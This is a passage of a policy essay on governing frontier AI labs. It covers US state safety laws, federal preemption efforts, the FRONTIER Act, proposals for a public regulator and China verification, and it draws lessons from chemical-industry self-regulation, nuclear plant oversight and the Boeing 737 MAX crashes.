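| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Similar to New York's, plus an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws limits the pace of development. They could slow a lab indirectly, because California can fine a company for violating its own framework. A lab that had promised to stop training at a certain threshold would break the law by continuing. But the risk of a fine also gives labs a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though it cited competition as the reason.

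The American fines are tiny for a leading lab. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August. At that rate the company takes in $1 million every eight minutes. The largest European fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue, which is enough to matter to an executive. The state laws may still influence a lab that fears bad publicity or doesn't want to give future plaintiffs proof that it broke the law.

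An annual audit also leaves long gaps. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks apart, and at that pace a lab would release four or five flagship models between audits. The auditor would learn whether the company usually follows its procedures, but by then customers might have been using a dangerous model for months.

### What Washington has done

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law setting safety rules for frontier labs, and the White House had spent a year trying to stop states from writing their own.

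In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal rules could override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

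Congress had been reluctant to ban state AI laws, and senators once rejected a broad ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Political pressure has worked better at stopping such laws. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

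In March the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all. Its framework would also stop states from penalising a developer when somebody else uses the developer's model to break the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with David Sacks's case for self-restraint. He defended the framework as an answer to 50 different state regimes, but his September post relied on labs paying heavily if their products enabled a cyberattack. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is one such user, so if "penalise" covers damages under state law, the framework would remove much of the liability that Sacks says keeps labs careful.

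The same administration has been willing to interfere with particular models. In May it considered requiring government clearance before some releases, which Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared to Food and Drug Administration reviews, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In June it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressing the Commerce Department to help reopen access to Anthropic's models. The government can already hold back a model, but labs have no published standard to meet and must depend on sympathetic officials.

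The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would require independent audits and incident reports. The commerce secretary could also suspend a lab's development, release or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No state law includes this power. It would let the government stop a single dangerous project in an emergency, but it would not set a normal pace for the industry.

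The bill came from a broader draft that provided for audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A lab that ignored one duty for a whole year could owe $365 million, about 0.6% of $65 billion.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." In November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, according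 to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and it would ban the release of superintelligence. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research, which today's models arguably already have, so whether the ban would cover them depends on how many criteria a model would have to meet.

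Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and a September poll found that 64% of Americans think AI has been developing too fast. But *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that lawmakers still disagree about whether a federal law should override state ones, and Trump could veto whatever they pass. Neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive law within a year.

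### Tom Wheeler's case for a public regulator

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, wants a regulator but rejects the kind of licensing that Sacks fears. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he looks for ways to ensure that labs make decisions in the public interest.

In the earlier *Licensing AI is not the answer*, Wheeler (2024) calls a licensing agency impractical and anti-competitive. He proposes technical and behavioural standards instead, with a dedicated regulator to write and enforce them. A lab could then release a model without waiting for permission, but the regulator could act if the lab broke a standard. In a podcast introduced in *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), Wheeler says that existing agencies lack the culture, structure and staff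 for the job.

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, which Wheeler wrote with Blair Levin, argues that without standards that bind every company, some will cut corners and leave society to bear the harm from unsafe products. This is the collective action problem again. Wheeler's remedy, binding standards, leaves labs free to compete on everything the standards don't cover.

Wheeler's approach avoids most of the delay that approval would cause. But enforcing a standard after release works only if the first serious violation is survivable. His standards would slow development only if they covered training. Someone also has to write them first, and engineers still disagree about how to test whether a capable model is safe.

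### Delay and the "DMV for AI"

Sacks calls a federal AI agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He says it would create long lines for model testing and approval.

Outside review could create queues. Suppose an agency can review eight models a year and labs submit ten. The backlog grows by two a year, so after three years six models are waiting, which is nine months of work. During the delay, patients wait for treatments that a better model might have helped to find, and companies keep using older software with flaws the new model could have fixed. Officials also get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one, so they have a reason to work slowly.

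Kahn answers that many industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they face inspections. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because an inspector knows what a clean kitchen looks like and can check one in an afternoon, while nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI agent will break into somebody else's computers.

Sacks's objection applies mainly to approval, since disclosure and auditing need not create a queue. The cost of approval depends on how many models need it. Suppose each month of delay to a model costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits, and a review takes two months. Reviewing ten models would cost $40 billion. If one of them carries a 5% chance of a $100 billion disaster that the review would prevent, the expected benefit is only $5 billion, so the rule does more harm than good. Reviewing only the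 dangerous model would cost $4 billion, which is less than the benefit. A sensible approval rule would therefore use a quick test to pick out the few models that need a long review, and the agency could start work while the lab was still running its own tests.

### Rules that favour the largest labs

The fear of regulatory capture is reasonable because complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If the paperwork cost $10 million a year, it would take about 0.015% of revenue at a lab earning $65 billion, 2% at one earning $500 million, and 50% at a start-up earning $20 million. The largest labs also have the most experts to lend to rule-writers, and can offer regulators well-paid jobs afterwards.

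Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. The laws partly support his claim. Illinois requires audits only of frontier developers earning more than $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These thresholds protect start-ups, but a small company with a dangerous model may escape the strictest duties. Lawmakers would have to lower the thresholds if training became much cheaper.

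A large company can also benefit from a weak rule. If a mild federal law overrode a strict state one, the labs would face less oversight and could still say they were regulated. Large technology companies have lobbied for a single national standard. Many have a good reason, since following 50 different laws is expensive, and Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argues that the burden falls hardest on small businesses. Trahan's proposal would partly address this concern by setting a national minimum, but companies would still have to follow any stricter state law.

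Self-regulation is also subject to capture. Under the White House accord, the six signatories choose their own auditors and will write the common standards. An outsider can at least challenge a biased public rule in court or vote out the politicians who passed it.

### Whether China would slow down too

Sacks argues that an approval agency would handicap the United States because China won't adopt the same constraints. If his estimate of the American lead is right, a year's delay could put a Chinese lab in front. The most powerful models would then come from companies not subject to American rules, and the world might be no safer.

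Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Neither point fully answers Sacks, because labelling rules don't slow a training run, and nuclear safety rules didn't require the United States to build fewer weapons than the Soviet Union.

Most of the rules under discussion would barely reduce the American lead over Chinese labs. Publishing a framework takes a few staff some weeks, and an audit can take place while training continues. The objection is serious when applied to long approval delays and limits on pace, but even then the lead also depends on other government policies. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped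 by then and Nvidia later halted its shipments of one major type. Selling that many chips could well help Chinese labs more than requiring annual audits in Illinois would.

China's government has said repeatedly that it wants international rules for AI. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. None of these statements commits China to slowing its labs down. Chinese officials also object to American restrictions on technology, so they might ask for looser chip controls in return for a limit on pace. Looser controls would also put the American lead at risk.

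Any such deal would need verification. Inspectors could count chips at declared data centres, measure how much electricity they use and check records of large training runs, but hidden chips would be harder to find. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them. If the work could be divided perfectly, the missing 50,000 would need 200 days to do what all million could do in ten. Inspectors would therefore detect a sudden, large effort more easily than a slow, secret one.

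Chips also move across borders. In November the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, and Nvidia began requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are. The same methods could help verify a treaty. But an algorithm that makes training cheaper is far easier to hide than a warehouse full of chips. Verification would probably work for a limit on very large training runs long before it worked for a ban on automated AI research.

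### Regulators without skill or independence

The US government's own AI testing centre is the best evidence for this objection. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, was long called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May it had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

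In June White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. They had already forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months.

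By November the centre had a new name that included "Super Intelligence" but no permanent leader. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who said that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its annual budget was $10 million, less than a frontier lab can spend in an afternoon and about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

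Critics worried that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. An equally real danger is that, if the centre had the power to approve models, a president could delay one lab's release because he disliked its chief executive and have a friend's approved without proper scrutiny. The belief that AI is too powerful for a few companies to control is also a reason to hesitate before giving that control to a few officials.

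More money wouldn't solve every problem, even if moving the centre closer to Trump brought it more funding and influence, as some people think it could. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Schruers similarly wants lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before they require one.

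The centre's condition is largely a political choice, though. Congress could give an agency its own funding, fixed terms for its leaders and a legal duty to publish. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and fees from the companies it regulates cover most of its budget. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have established the testing centre in law and given it $300 million over three years, ten times its current rate of funding.

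Private auditors could supply some of the missing skill, but the government would have to stop labs from choosing the most lenient one. A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general wants safety decisions made by experienced people "unburdened by profit maximization", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). An auditor that a lab hires and can replace may not meet that description.

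A weak agency can still do useful work by collecting and publishing incident reports, which takes only a small staff. Approving models is harder, because the agency has to understand them nearly as well as the labs do and withstand pressure from both the labs and the president. The American centre could not safely approve models in its current state.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

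City Journal argues that self-regulation offers the best chance of sensible AI measures. Other dangerous industries have tried it, and researchers have measured some of the results.

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies, facing public anger and the threat of new laws, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Members of their trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

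King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared how fast members of the programme and other chemical companies improved between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions reports that US law requires plants to file, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies had been more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit penalties, companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without improving.

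Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. Later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this. One found that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Another found that it cut accidents by more than two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. As Sacks would predict, self-regulation seems to have worked only where the companies themselves bore the harm.

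The comparison with AI has limits. Chemical plants report their emissions in pounds every year, but nobody has a similar measure of how much danger a lab creates. The researchers could also compare hundreds of chemical companies, while there are only a few frontier labs and nearly all have made some promises. Still, the researchers could test Responsible Care only because a law made members and non-members disclose the same information.

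### Nuclear operators and their regulator

The American nuclear industry ran a much stricter scheme. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that operated nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades secret from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives, so a manager whose plant does badly is embarrassed in front of his peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades.

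Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, found that peer pressure within the industry had considerable force, because everyone knew another bad accident could close every plant in the country. But INPO also relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the top executives soon left.

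Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after INPO's founding. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined, leaving none for comparison, and the government tightened its own rules at the same time. Both INPO and the commission also failed to notice that acid had eaten almost through the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers discovered in 2002.

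INPO is the most encouraging model for people who want labs to check one another, since it combined the industry's knowledge with the government's power. But most nuclear companies in the 1980s were local monopolies, so a plant in Ohio lost no customers by teaching a plant in Georgia to run more safely. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, so each has reason to hide its methods from the other. They also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back up checks on one another.

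### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Even a regulator with strong powers can hand too much of its work to the company it oversees. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve every new airliner, but it lets selected Boeing employees do many of the checks. This saves money and uses the people who know the aircraft best. The main argument for letting AI labs judge their own models is the same.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single faulty sensor. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without properly informing the officials responsible. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay the company considered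 potentially catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who worked on the regulator's behalf knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the regulator.

Boeing was rushing to match a new Airbus. It had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down anything new in the cockpit. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

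Boeing had every incentive that Sacks describes. It faced lawsuits, its airline customers could turn to Airbus, and investors could sell its shares. It still underestimated the danger, and the crashes eventually cost it more than $20 billion. The regulator didn't prevent the crashes either, because it had let Boeing control much of the information it received. Outside authority did limit the damage afterwards. Aviation authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, and American regulators kept it out of service for 20 months.

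In December 2020 Congress gave the aviation agency the power to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal to interfere with their work. AI auditors would at least start out as outsiders, and the Illinois law requires them to be independent. In other ways an AI regulator would have a harder job. Aircraft engineers work from written standards based on a century of accidents, and an aircraft's design changes slowly once it has been approved, while an AI model can gain new tools within weeks. A regulator could order a lab to switch off a model on its own servers, but it couldn't shut down copies that people had already downloaded.
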